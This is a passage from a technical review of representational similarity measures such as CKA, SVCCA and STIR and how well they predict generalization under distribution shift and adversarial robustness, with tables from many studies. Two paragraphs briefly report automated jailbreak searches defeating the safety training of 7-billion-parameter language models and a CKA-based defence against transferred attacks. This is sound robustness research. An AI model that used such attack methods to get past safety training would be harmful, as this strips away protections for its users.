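The moderate correlations come from 100 BERT models that McCoy, Min and Linzen released with *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020). All started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random choices made during fine-tuning. Their accuracy was similar on ordinary MNLI pairs but ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on part of a test set called HANS.

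HANS contains pairs such as "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". The second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it. A model that relies on shared words gets such pairs wrong, although this shortcut often works on ordinary pairs.

All the measures correlated with accuracy on these sentences, even though the researchers computed the distances on ordinary MNLI data. Kendall's τ is another rank correlation. If there are no ties, (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order. For CKA, τ was 0.33, so in about 66% of pairs of models, the one further from the reference also had the larger accuracy gap. For PWCCA the figure was 71%, and chance would give 50%.

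PWCCA did best here, although it had failed the specificity check. The large distances it gave between models with different seeds, which had looked like noise, evidently reflected in part how those models handle misleading sentences. Ding and colleagues drew the same conclusion. The mean canonical correlation did about as well as PWCCA, with an average of 0.58 over the twelve layers.

The choice of layer also mattered. CKA's correlation peaked at 0.66 in layer 7 and dropped to 0.19 in layer 12, the last layer, where PWCCA still reached 0.57. A researcher who compared only the last layers with CKA, as many studies do, would have missed the much stronger correlation in layer 7.

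Ding and colleagues pointed out that the measures can detect such differences without access to shifted data. The distances can be computed without it, but choosing the reference model requires it, because the reference is the model with the highest accuracy on HANS. No other model does better on HANS, so a greater distance from the reference suggests lower accuracy. If the reference were an average model, a distant model might be much worse or much better.

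### Where it did not

Ding and colleagues offered the last three rows of the table as a challenge for future measures. For language, they took ten smaller BERT models that other researchers had pretrained with different seeds and fine-tuned each with ten more seeds, for 100 models in total. They tested these on sentence pairs whose relationship depends on antonyms or numbers. For images, they trained 100 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and measured their accuracy on the 19 kinds of corruption in CIFAR-10-C.

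On the number pairs, the correlations at most layers were too small to distinguish from chance. On the antonym pairs, they were weak but positive, and for CKA they were significant at the 5% level in six of eight layers. However, the significance test assumes 100 independent models, and these models share ten pretraining runs, so it overstates the evidence.

For the ResNets, CKA's average correlation ranged from 0.16 for one type of noise to −0.15 for changes in contrast. The overall τ of 0.038 means CKA put about 52% of pairs in the right order. Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.139 for CKA on the same corruptions, which is somewhat higher but still low.

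### Why networks that differ only in their seed are a hard case

Networks that differ only in their seed have nearly the same accuracy on ordinary inputs. For the 100 ResNets, accuracy on clean images had a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points. The training data does not determine what makes one of these networks better than another on shifted data, so this difference may barely affect their representations of ordinary inputs.

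For example, suppose one neuron in each of two models gives the answer as +1 or −1, with both answers equally common. One model judges by shared words and the other by grammar, and they disagree on 1% of ordinary sentence pairs. The correlation between the neurons is then 0.98 and their CKA is 0.96. On a test set of misleading pairs, the models disagree every time. The difference in strategy lowers CKA by 0.04 on ordinary data, and other differences between seeds that affect neither strategy can easily lower it by more.

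Ding and colleagues suggested two reasons why accuracy was harder to predict on their challenge set than on HANS. Accuracy varied less between the models, so there was less to predict, and variation from pretraining and fine-tuning together may be harder to account for. If pretraining seeds change the representations a lot but hardly affect accuracy on number pairs, the distances mostly reflect which models share a pretraining run.

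Even an ideal measure would not reach a correlation of 1 with the accuracy gap, because two models can have equal accuracy but fail on different sentences. Their representations should then differ even though the gap is zero. Ding and colleagues therefore expected correlations well below 1 in every part of the benchmark and looked for measures that do well across many parts.

### Can a score reveal differences in training?

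A similarity score might also help indirectly, by showing that two networks were trained differently in a way known to affect robustness. The *ReSi* benchmark (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) includes a test of this. It has six tests, which Islam and colleagues used to evaluate MKA, and covers 24 measures and 14 architectures for images, language and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other).

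Three of the tests concern differences in training. The researchers trained groups of five networks, with the same kind of training within each group, and checked whether networks from the same group scored as more similar than networks from different groups.

- In the label test, the groups differed in how many training labels were random.
- In the shortcut test, they differed in how reliably an artificial feature gave away the correct label.
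- In the augmentation test, they differed in how strongly the researchers altered the training inputs, which is a common way to make networks ignore irrelevant changes.

The results below are for ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes and BERT on film reviews. A value of 1 means every pair from the same group scored higher than every pair from different groups. Random scores would give roughly the share of pairs that come from the same group, which is 0.17 for five groups of five.

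| Test | CKA, ResNet | SVCCA, ResNet | CKA, BERT | SVCCA, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Shortcuts | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Augmentation | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The augmentation test is the most relevant to robustness because the researchers compared the networks on unaltered test inputs. CKA separated the ResNets well by how much augmentation they had received, so augmentation detectably changes how these networks represent ordinary images. SVCCA separated them much less well. The shortcut test is weaker evidence about ordinary inputs because its probe inputs contained randomly assigned shortcuts, which break the link between shortcut and class and reveal which networks rely on the shortcut.

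Across all six tests, CKA ranked first of the 24 measures for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. SVCCA ranked eighth, twenty-second and nineteenth. Klabunde and colleagues found no measure that did well everywhere and advised choosing one to suit the task. None of their tests measured accuracy on shifted data. Even on ordinary data, CKA's correlation with differences in accuracy was only 0.36 for the ResNets and −0.06 for BERT.

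### Do similarities on one dataset hold on another?

Accuracy on shifted data would be easier to predict from ordinary data if networks that look alike on ordinary inputs also looked alike on shifted ones. Brown, Shapiro and colleagues tested this in *Wild Comparisons* (2024) by keeping the networks fixed and changing the inputs used to compare them. The similarity scores changed when the inputs came from a different distribution or from a small part of the training distribution, such as a single class. The ranking of those scores changed little for what they called reasonable datasets, so if network A was more similar to B than C was, this usually remained true.

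The survey by Klabunde and colleagues likewise reports a significant correlation between similarity on ordinary and on shifted inputs, though its strength depends heavily on the dataset. Even so, similarity can be lower on shifted inputs. In *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity*, Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023) used a measure that scores each input separately. They perturbed 10% of the test inputs and compared networks that differed only in their starting weights. The networks' representations were less similar on the perturbed inputs than on the rest, so a high score on clean inputs can overstate how similar two networks are on other kinds of input.

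*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these comparisons. They computed CKA between all pairs of 64 image networks on each of 23 datasets, ranging from everyday photographs to medical images, then correlated the scores for every two datasets. The mean correlation was 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The ranking of network pairs by similarity was therefore largely stable across datasets, although the CKA values often changed.

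The training objective had the most effect on how consistent the similarities between networks were across datasets. They were most consistent among networks that had learned from images without labels, and least consistent between networks trained to classify images and networks trained to match images with captions. Similarities on aircraft photographs or medical images also often differed from those on other datasets, so researchers have the least reason to rely on scores from ordinary images when they want to use a network on unusual ones.

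Ciernik and colleagues also compared the CKA between two networks with the difference in their accuracy on the same dataset. On single-domain datasets, such as flowers, networks with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations. On ImageNet the relationship was weak, and many pairs of accurate networks had dissimilar representations.

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) found a closer link between representations and behaviour in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*. They compared 19 image networks on 20 datasets, including silhouettes and images with altered textures. They trained a linear classifier on each network's representations and measured how closely each pair of classifiers agreed in their outputs and errors. The average correlation between representational similarity and this agreement was 0.70 for Procrustes, 0.66 for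 CKA and 0.22 for CCA. Some of the networks were untrained, and the measures' ability to separate them from trained ones probably accounts for part of the correlation.

Bo and colleagues computed both the scores and the behaviour on the same dataset, so someone who wanted to use this link for shifted data would need shifted inputs. One might hope to combine their result with that of Ciernik and colleagues, and reason that similarity on ordinary data predicts similarity on shifted data, which in turn predicts behaviour there. But correlations don't chain in this way. If two links have correlations *a* and *b*, the correlation between the ends can lie anywhere in

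$$ab\pm\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} .$$

For *a* = 0.76 and *b* = 0.66, the correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.99. So even if *a* and *b* came from the same set of networks, they would not show whether scores on ordinary data predict behaviour on shifted data. A researcher has to measure that correlation directly, as Ding and colleagues did.

### Results from 2026

In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) compared similarity scores with a much simpler predictor, accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. They used 48 combinations of architecture, training objective and regularisation. On the PACS dataset, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, they trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. They did the same on two larger datasets. The table shows each predictor's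 rank correlation with accuracy on the left-out style.

| Dataset | CKA | SVCCA | Ordinary validation accuracy | Circuit alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Office-Home | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| DomainNet | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The last column is their own measure, which compares a network's circuits, the parts that produce its prediction for a class, across styles. They applied CKA and SVCCA to numerical summaries of these circuits, comparing each network with itself across styles. The figures therefore do not show how well the usual score, which compares two networks on the same inputs, would predict shifted accuracy. They do show that a score can correlate with shifted accuracy and still predict it less well than validation accuracy, which is very easy to measure. Validation accuracy would be of little use for the BERT models of McCoy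 and colleagues, because it is nearly the same for all of them.

Disagreement between networks can also indicate which inputs a classifier is more likely to get wrong. In *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) checked whether three large image networks gave each image the same nearest neighbours, and compared the result with the error of a classifier built on one of the networks. Over nine datasets, disagreement and error had an average Kendall correlation of 0.18, which means that ranking by disagreement put 59% of pairs in the right order of error. The measure is neither CKA nor SVCCA, and the study concerns individual images, not the robustness of a whole network.

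There is little evidence on current language models. The BERT models that Ding and colleagues studied are small by today's standards. The ReSi benchmark includes a larger model, SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, but does not test whether similarity predicts its accuracy on shifted text.

### Predicting accuracy and certifying robustness

Even if a similarity measure correlated highly with accuracy on shifted data, it would not show that a network is robust. Ding and colleagues' benchmark uses differences in accuracy, and two networks with the same accuracy may both be poor. On HANS, even the best of the 100 models, which served as the reference, got more than 40% of the misleading sentences wrong. A model with exactly the same representations and final layer would have a distance of zero from it and the same high error rate.

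A correlation also applies only to the shift it was measured on. The antonym and number tests used the same 100 models and, apart from the choice of reference, the same distances between them, but the correlation for CKA was 0.23 on one test and 0.12 on the other. Checking a score against fog and blur therefore does not show how well it works for sketches.

Finally, a rank correlation describes a collection of networks rather than any one of them. CKA might order 66% of pairs correctly, but its scores don't show which ones. Such a correlation may be good enough for choosing which of 100 models to test first, but certifying robustness requires a bound for the individual network, such as one derived from its Lipschitz constant.

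## What do the scores show when robust and standard networks are compared?

Many of the networks in the prediction studies differed only in their random seed, so there may have been little difference in robustness for a score to reflect. Adversarial training creates a much larger difference. In *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (2022), Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues used CKA to compare robust and standard networks layer by layer, on clean and perturbed images.

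They trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, most of them with 28 layers and ten times the standard width, and ordinary ResNets on ImageNette and ImageWoof, two subsets of ImageNet. The attacks could change each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on the ImageNet subsets. The researchers used PGD with ten steps for training and twenty for testing. The CIFAR-10 networks had these accuracies:

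| Network | Clean training images | Clean test images | Perturbed training images | Perturbed test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 94.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Robust | 100% | 87.6% | 98.2% | 44.2% |

(Other tables in the paper give robust test accuracies of 46% and 49% for networks of the same design.)

### Scores on clean images

On clean images from all three datasets, the robust and standard networks had very low CKA with each other across almost all pairs of layers. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found a similar divide with a different measure. Nine robust ImageNet networks were much less similar to standard networks than to robust networks with similar training.

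Adversarial training also made even distant layers within a network resemble each other, and the block structure seen in the standard networks almost disappeared. The block structure became fainter as Cianfarani and colleagues raised the size of the training perturbations from 2/255 to 16/255. They repeated the comparison on a smaller ResNet with SVCCA and the Procrustes distance, and by both measures distant layers were again more similar in the robust network. Seven robust networks from RobustBench, with various architectures and training methods, also lacked the block structure.

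CKA on clean images even reflected overfitting during adversarial training. After about 30 passes through the training data, the loss on perturbed validation images began to rise while the training loss kept falling. From then on, the later layers' representations of clean images became less similar to what they had been at that point, while those of the early layers hardly changed. This pattern did not appear with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training.

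These results count against the claim that scores on ordinary images offer no insight into robustness, but they concern adversarial robustness. The researchers found that networks trained to withstand common corruptions, such as changes in weather, differed much less from standard networks. Anyone who identified robust networks by their low similarity scores with a standard network would therefore miss many that cope well with this kind of distribution shift.

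### Could a score identify the robust network?

CKA is symmetric, so a low score between a robust network and a standard one does not show which is robust. Nanda and colleagues' scores suggest that comparing both with a third network whose robustness is known makes it easy to tell them apart.

Without such a reference, one could compute CKA between the layers of each network and pick the one whose distant layers are more alike. This would have worked for the networks of Cianfarani and colleagues, but other causes can produce the same pattern. In their experiments, making a robust network narrower had a similar effect to training it on larger perturbations. Nguyen and colleagues removed or weakened the block structure with several ordinary training methods that don't use adversarial examples, so a missing block structure doesn't necessarily mean that a network is robust. Randomly altering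 the colours of training images reduced the block structure, as did using smaller training batches and starting from a network trained on other data. Shake-Shake regularization, which randomly mixes parallel branches of a network during training, eliminated it at every network size they tested.

Greater similarity between layers can also accompany lower robustness. In *No Free Efficiency*, Liu, Sakuma and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of image classifiers to the same clean accuracy on different parts of a dataset. One network in each pair learned from a small set of images that a scoring method rated as most valuable, the other from a larger set of low-rated ones. Neither received adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, both classified about 48% of test images correctly, but the network trained on the valuable images was more fragile. During a PGD attack, it classified an image correctly for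 1.3 steps on average, compared with 3.9 for the other. The fragile network's later layers were also more similar to one another, whereas Cianfarani and colleagues found more similarity between layers in the robust network.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the valuable images are easy, typical ones, which leave the later layers little to refine. Another possible cause is the size of the training set, since the fragile networks learned from fewer images and small training sets make block structure more likely. The evidence is colour charts for two datasets, and the study did not test whether CKA predicts fragility across many networks.

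The same paper extends the argument to language models with 7 billion parameters, trained for mathematical reasoning. An automated search for prompts that defeat safety training succeeded in 99% and 100% of cases against two models trained with a simplified procedure, and in 92% against a conventionally trained model. In the first two models, neighbouring layers also became similar earlier in the network. But the training procedures differed in several ways, so it is hard to tell how the similarity relates to the vulnerability.

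Splitting CKA by class also gives inconclusive results. Cianfarani and colleagues measured the contributions of same-class and different-class image pairs separately. They expected same-class pairs to contribute less in robust networks than in standard ones, which would fit the robust networks' lower clean accuracy. This was true on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, but on ImageWoof same-class pairs contributed much more in the robust networks.

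### Clean and perturbed versions of the same images

Cianfarani and colleagues then used CKA to compare one layer's representations of clean images with the same layer's representations of adversarially perturbed versions of those images. They put the two sets of representations in separate matrices, with each image and its perturbed version in the same row.

In the standard networks, this score started near 1 in the early layers and fell to nearly zero by the last. In the robust networks it stayed high almost throughout and dropped only in about the last ten layers. The formula is unchanged, but the inputs now include the changes that a robust network is meant to withstand, and the score distinguishes the two kinds of network without a reference network.

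At the output, however, the score largely restates robust accuracy. Suppose that a network sorts images into ten equally common classes and outputs 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others. It classifies all clean images correctly. An attack leaves a share *p* of the predictions unchanged and scatters the rest evenly over the other nine classes. Linear CKA between the clean and perturbed outputs is then

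$$\text{CKA}=\left(\frac{10p-1}{9}\right)^2 .$$

If the attack always succeeds, *p* is 0 and CKA is 1/81, or about 0.01. If it succeeds half the time, CKA is 0.20. Computing the score requires running the attack, and anyone who has run the attack can count the errors directly.

Counting errors is also safer than computing CKA between clean and perturbed outputs. If an attack swapped each class for a different one, always turning cats into dogs and dogs into horses, for example, robust accuracy would be 0% but CKA would be 1, because CKA ignores the order of the output neurons. The attack that reversed the output of network *B* in the earlier example is close to a two-class version of this, and CKA between its clean and perturbed outputs is 0.96.

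### What the early layers contain

Unlike robust accuracy, the scores for the inner layers show where in a network the clean and perturbed representations diverge. On the ImageNet subsets, CKA between the two representations remained high for up to the first third of a standard network's layers. Cianfarani and colleagues concluded that the early layers are robust to adversarial perturbations even in standard networks.

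That conclusion goes too far. In a ResNet, the layers after a residual block receive only that block's output. So if the last layer gives the wrong answer, the early blocks must have passed on a difference large enough to cause it. A CKA near 1 shows only that this difference is small compared with the differences between images. The later layers then amplify it, much as network *B* multiplies a faint noise by ten.

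Other evidence suggests that early layers matter a great deal. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) compares CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, with versions of it that others had made robust through further training. The first block of the robust versions had very low CKA with every layer of the standard model. Replacing only the standard model's embedding layer, which turns image patches into vectors, with the one from a robust version raised accuracy from 0% to 55.0% under a strong set of attacks that changed pixel values by up to 4/255. Low CKA had correctly identified the part of the network that mattered here, but the replacement was needed to prove it. CLIP's architecture may differ from a ResNet in this respect, so the result does not show that early layers are equally important in the networks of Cianfarani and colleagues.

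### Is more similarity under attack always better?

CKA between clean and perturbed images is higher in a robust network than in a standard one, as expected. Among robust networks, CKA is a less reliable guide to robustness. Cianfarani and colleagues found that as they made robust networks wider, clean and perturbed representations grew less similar, but accuracy under attack rose from 42.9% at the standard width to 48.9% at ten times that width.

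Comparing different attacks gives a similar result. The researchers also trained CIFAR-10 networks against four other kinds of perturbation, including artificial snow. The network trained against snow was the only one whose clean and perturbed representations were not highly similar. Yet it classified 67% of images correctly under its own attack, compared with 46% for the network trained against small changes in pixel values. Snow covers parts of the image, so a network may well represent the snow and still recognise the object. The two accuracies are also hard to compare because the attacks differ in difficulty.

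Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, make the stronger claim that increasing this similarity improves robustness, especially near the end of the network. They studied contrastive learning, which uses no class labels and trains a network to give two altered copies of one picture similar representations and different pictures dissimilar ones. They compared it with a version that uses labels and with ordinary supervised training, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

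With all three methods, standard networks represented clean and perturbed images very differently, mostly in the later layers, and adversarial training brought the representations much closer together. The adversarially trained network that used contrastive learning without labels still had a dip in CKA in its intermediate layers, and it was less robust than the other adversarially trained networks. When the researchers trained this whole network further on perturbed images with labels, the dip shrank and robustness improved. Training on larger perturbations also raised CKA, again mostly in the later layers.

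This result extends the main finding of Cianfarani and colleagues to other training methods. Ghofrani and colleagues changed the training, and both similarity and robustness changed with it, so the result does not establish that similarity causes robustness. One could test for causation by adding a term to the training objective that directly raises CKA between clean and perturbed images, then checking whether robust accuracy also rises.

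In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) argue that ranking defences by the stability of their representations can give the opposite order to ranking them by robust accuracy. They measured how far an attack moves an image's representation, relative to the typical distance between two clean images, rather than using CKA. They tested 48 small networks that classified handwritten digits, using single-step attacks.

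The disagreement mostly comes from the choice of attack. In one of their attacks, every pixel changes by ε. In another, only the pixel with the largest gradient changes by ε and the rest change by less, so the attack is much weaker. At the largest setting, networks trained against the weak attack lost 17 percentage points of accuracy under it, while those trained against the strong attack lost 33 points under theirs. The weakly trained networks therefore looked more robust, although their representations moved further on average across all the attacks. When both kinds of network face the strong attack, the two rankings agree:

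| Training | Accuracy lost under the strong attack | Relative movement of the representation |
|---|---|---|
| Against the strong attack | 33 points | 0.21 |
| Against the weak attack | 72 points | 0.30 |
| Standard | 86 points | 0.41 |

The two columns are still not interchangeable, because a representation can move less and yet cross the boundary between two classes. Compared with standard training, training against the weak attack reduced the movement by 28% but the loss of accuracy by only 16%.

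### Comparing directions around a single image

CKA can also compare how two networks respond to small changes without an attack. Kvinge, Jorgenson and colleagues (2022), in *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames*, take a single image *x* and a set of small changes to it, such as making it slightly brighter or turning it by two degrees. They call this set of directions a frame. Let $f_j(t,x)$ be the image after change *j* with strength *t*, and let *F* be the network up to the layer of interest. The representation then moves in the direction

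$$m_j=\frac{\partial}{\partial t}F\big(f_j(t,x)\big)\Big|_{t=0}.$$

The researchers approximate this by applying a very small change and recording the difference. The vectors $m_1,\dots,m_k$ form the rows of a matrix, and frame CKA is the CKA between two networks' matrices.

The earlier networks *A* and *B*, which compute *s* and *s* + 10*r*, illustrate how frame CKA differs from ordinary CKA. Here the frame consists of equal small changes in *s*, *r* and a third input *q*, which neither network uses. Per unit change in *s*, *r* and *q*, the output of *A* changes by 1, 0 and 0, and the output of *B* changes by 1, 10 and 0. Frame CKA is the squared correlation between these two lists, about 0.18, compared with 0.99 for CKA on ordinary inputs. The faint noise *r* counts as much as the signal *s* in frame CKA because the frame doesn't depend on how much each input usually varies.

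Kvinge and colleagues used frame CKA to compare ResNets adversarially trained on ImageNet with perturbations of different maximum Euclidean lengths. A network trained with perturbations of up to 5 was more similar to one trained with up to 3 than to one trained with up to 0.1, which is close to standard training. So frame CKA reflects the strength of adversarial training. The evidence is a set of colour charts, one of which compares a network with itself, and the researchers did not relate the scores to robust accuracy.

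Frame CKA does not measure how sensitive a network is, because CKA ignores the overall scale of a matrix. If we replace the change in *s* with a change in another unused input, the networks *s* + 10*r* and *s* + 0.1*r* have a frame CKA of exactly 1, although noise affects the first a hundred times more than the second. Frame CKA also depends on which changes are chosen. Kvinge and colleagues used 19 changes per image, but an image of the size they describe has about 150,000 values, and an attacker can combine changes in all of them.

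The layers of an adversarially trained network differed more from one another than those of a standard network when measured with frame CKA, whereas Cianfarani and colleagues found them more alike using ordinary CKA on clean images. Heavy augmentation of the training images also made layers less alike under frame CKA, but the effect was weaker. Whether adversarial training makes layers more or less alike therefore depends on which changes the matrices contain.

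### Similarity and attacks that transfer

Adversarial examples computed on one network often fool another, and one might expect this to happen more when the two have similar representations. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies this connection by comparing convolutional networks with CKA, and *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) uses CKA to estimate the risk from such attacks.

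Cianfarani and colleagues had examined the same question with Wide ResNets. The table shows some of their results for attacks computed on a network ten times the standard width and tested on one five times the standard width.

| Attack computed on | Network under attack | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 94.7% | 4% |
| Standard | Robust | 86.0% | 84% |
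| Robust | Robust | 86.0% | 63% |
| Robust | Standard | 94.7% | 79% |

On the perturbed images, CKA was high between the early layers of two standard networks or two robust ones, but it dropped right after the input layer when a robust network was compared with a standard one. The researchers interpreted this difference as the reason attacks on robust networks transfer so poorly to standard ones.

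Similarity and attack transfer go together here, but similarity cannot explain everything in the table. An attack computed on a robust network lowered the standard network's accuracy by about 16 points, while an attack computed on the standard network lowered the robust network's accuracy by only about 2. CKA between the two networks on clean images is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this difference. The robust network resists these attacks because most small perturbations would do little to it, wherever they came from.

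*AnchorRep* (2026) uses the expected connection between CKA and attack transfer to defend language models. It trains a small add-on that lowers the CKA between a model and a fixed second model on harmful prompts, so that attacks developed on one should no longer work on the other. Such a defence has to be tested with actual attacks, because a model could lower its CKA score without losing the weaknesses that an attack exploits. Davari and colleagues were able to change CKA scores while barely changing a network's outputs.

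## How can one test whether two networks ignore the same input changes?

One way to test whether two networks ignore the same input changes is to find changes that one ignores and apply them to the other. Nanda and colleagues used this idea in their measure STIR (similarity through inverted representations).

### Representation inversion

The search method, representation inversion, goes back to work by Mahendran and Vedaldi in 2014. It looks for a new image *x′* that a network represents in almost the same way as an original image *x*. Let $m_1$ be the network up to the layer of interest. The search starts from some other image, often random noise, and changes its pixels by gradient descent to reduce

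$$\mathcal L(x')=\|m_1(x')-m_1(x)\| .$$

The network's weights stay fixed. Exact matches are hard to reach, so Nanda and colleagues accept *x′* if the remaining difference is at most a small fraction δ of the length of $m_1(x)$.

Many images can meet this condition. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, but the last layer before the output of a ResNet-18, the network Nanda and colleagues used most, has only 512 neurons. Even if the network were linear, an image could change in at least 2,560 independent directions without changing that layer's representation.

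The network's training affects which of these images the search finds. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) inverted standard and robust ResNets trained on ImageNet and on a restricted version of it. With a standard network, the new image often looked like the starting image, although its representation nearly matched that of the original. With a robust network, it looked like the original, even when the original belonged to a class missing from the training data.

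Engstrom and colleagues also limited how far the search could move from the starting image. In a standard network, the search could come close to the original image's representation within a short distance. In a robust network, it could do so only when the limit was much larger than the perturbations used in training.

### How STIR works

STIR compares a reference network $m_1$ with a target network $m_2$ in four steps:

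1. Take a set of images *X*, usually from the training distribution.
2. For each image, find a new image that the reference network represents almost identically. Call the new set *X′*.
3. Feed both sets to the target network.
4. Compute linear CKA between the target's two representation matrices, with each original and its new image in the same row.

The score is the average over *k* repetitions:

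$$\text{STIR}(m_2\mid m_1)=\frac1k\sum_{X'}\text{CKA}\big(m_2(X),\,m_2(X')\big).$$

A score near 1 is supposed to mean that the target network also ignores the input changes that the reference network ignores. Swapping the roles of the two networks requires a new search and can give a different score.

The table compares ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 training images and the last layer before the output. Where the table gives two values, each network served as the reference in turn.

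| Reference | Target | CKA on ordinary images | STIR | Same prediction on the new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 0.97 | 0.61 and 0.56 | 52% and 35% |
| Robust | Robust | 0.94 | 0.93 and 0.94 | 89% and 90% |
| Robust | Standard | 0.54 | 0.51 | 56% |
| Standard | Robust | 0.54 | 0.41 | 14% |

(One sentence in the paper swaps the labels of the last two rows. The values here follow its tables.)

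STIR reverses CKA's ranking of the standard and robust pairs, and the networks' predictions support STIR's ranking. The two standard networks are accurate on ordinary images, but their predictions differ on about half or more of the new ones.

When the reference is robust, however, STIR adds little to CKA. A robust reference gives a STIR of about 0.94 with a robust target and 0.51 with a standard one, while CKA on ordinary images gives 0.94 and 0.54. This is probably because inverting a robust network produces images that resemble the originals, so STIR compares the networks on nearly ordinary images. STIR and CKA differ most when both networks are standard.

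The last row also shows that a STIR score is not the share of invariances that two networks have in common. A score of 0.41 went with 14% agreement in predictions, barely more than the 10% expected by chance with ten classes.

### Can STIR show which network is more robust?

Nanda and colleagues next compared three ResNet-18 networks of differing robustness. The first received adversarial training with ten steps of PGD to find each perturbation, the second received adversarial training with one step, and the third received standard training. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under adversarial perturbations of Euclidean length up to 1.

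| Reference | Robust accuracy of reference | STIR, ten-step target | STIR, one-step target | STIR, standard target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step | 51.5% | – | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| One-step | 34.6% | 0.86 | – | 0.52 |
| Standard | 0% | 0.41 | 0.34 | – |

In all three pairs, STIR was higher when the more robust network was the reference, as Nanda and colleagues had expected. They suggest that adversarial training removes "bad" invariances found in standard networks, so a robust network shares few of a standard network's invariances, while a standard network shares more of a robust one's.

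A high STIR score therefore does not show that the target is robust. In each pair, the less robust network scored higher as the target. If a standard network represents a picture of noise and a photograph of a cat in the same way, a good network should represent them differently, and it gets a low score for doing so. Judging robustness with STIR requires either the scores in both directions or a reference network whose invariances are known to be desirable.

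The difference between the two directions is also only a rough guide. It was 0.10 between the ten-step and standard networks but 0.18 between the one-step and standard networks, although the first pair differs more in robust accuracy. The difference of 0.07 between the two adversarially trained networks is not much larger than the roughly 0.04 between the earlier table's two standard networks, neither of which has any robust accuracy.

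### Layers, datasets and training methods

Nanda and colleagues also applied STIR layer by layer to networks that differed only in their starting weights. In standard ResNets and VGG networks (an older convolutional design without skip connections), shared invariance was high in the early layers and fell towards the output. In robust networks, it stayed high throughout. The later layers of standard networks with different starting weights can therefore be highly similar by CKA even when they ignore different input changes.

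STIR scores between a network trained on CIFAR-10 and one trained on CIFAR-100 also fell with depth. According to slides by Nanda and colleagues, the scores dropped more in the later layers than CKA scores did, and were almost zero in the final layers. Adversarial training raised the STIR scores in all layers, even though the datasets differed.

The researchers also simulated a model that developers update as more data arrive. They trained one network on 5,000 images, the next on 10,000, and so on up to 45,000. STIR between successive networks rose and then levelled off. If the previous version's invariances are worth preserving, a developer could use such a comparison to check whether an update preserves them.

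ResNets shared more invariances with one another than with VGG networks, but after adversarial training even networks with different architectures had high STIR scores. Nanda and colleagues also compared three ResNet-18s, one trained with ordinary adversarial training and the others with its variants TRADES and MART. All three had similar clean and robust accuracy, but most of the STIR scores between them were only around 0.5. Two networks can therefore be similarly robust to small perturbations but differ in what else they ignore. The scores were much higher between VGG-16 networks, so how much the training method matters depends on the architecture.

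### How the search and CKA affect the score

A STIR score depends on which of the many possible new images the search finds. The earlier networks *A* and *B*, which compute *s* and *s* + 10*r*, show this. With *A* as the reference, the search adjusts *s* but leaves *r* at its starting value, because *r* has no effect on *A*. The table shows *B*'s STIR score for three ways of choosing that starting value. The last column shows how much *B*'s output changes. It is the mean squared difference between *B*'s outputs for an original and a new input, divided by the mean squared difference between its outputs for two ordinary inputs.

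| Starting value of *r* | STIR of *B* | Relative change in *B*'s output |
|---|---|---|
| Random, standard deviation 0.01 (as in ordinary inputs) | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Random, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.04 | 12 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.99 | 12 |

The networks are the same in all three rows. Between the first two rows, changing only the spread of the starting values lowers the score from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The third row shows a fault that STIR inherits from CKA. Every search starts from the same value, so *B*'s output for each new input is *s* + 5. This is always positive, so *B* assigns all the inputs to one class. The score is still 0.99 because CKA subtracts the average before comparing.

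Measuring the change directly avoids this fault. *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (Ono, Yamashita and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure like the one in the last column, where 0 means no change and 1 means a change as large as that between two different pictures.

Nanda and colleagues drew each pixel of the starting image at random from the full range of values and found that scores were fairly stable across draws. But this result does not cover a different range of starting images, which is how the first two rows differ.

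The objective of the search can matter even more. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) inverted networks with three objectives and compared the results with human perception. The first objective only matched the representation. The second also required the match to survive small rotations, rescalings and colour changes, which favours natural-looking images. The third rewarded images that look unlike the original. The researchers then used an automatic measure of perceptual distance to count how often the new image was closer to the original than to the starting image.

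| CIFAR-10 network | Robust accuracy | Match only | Natural-looking images favoured | Unlike images favoured |
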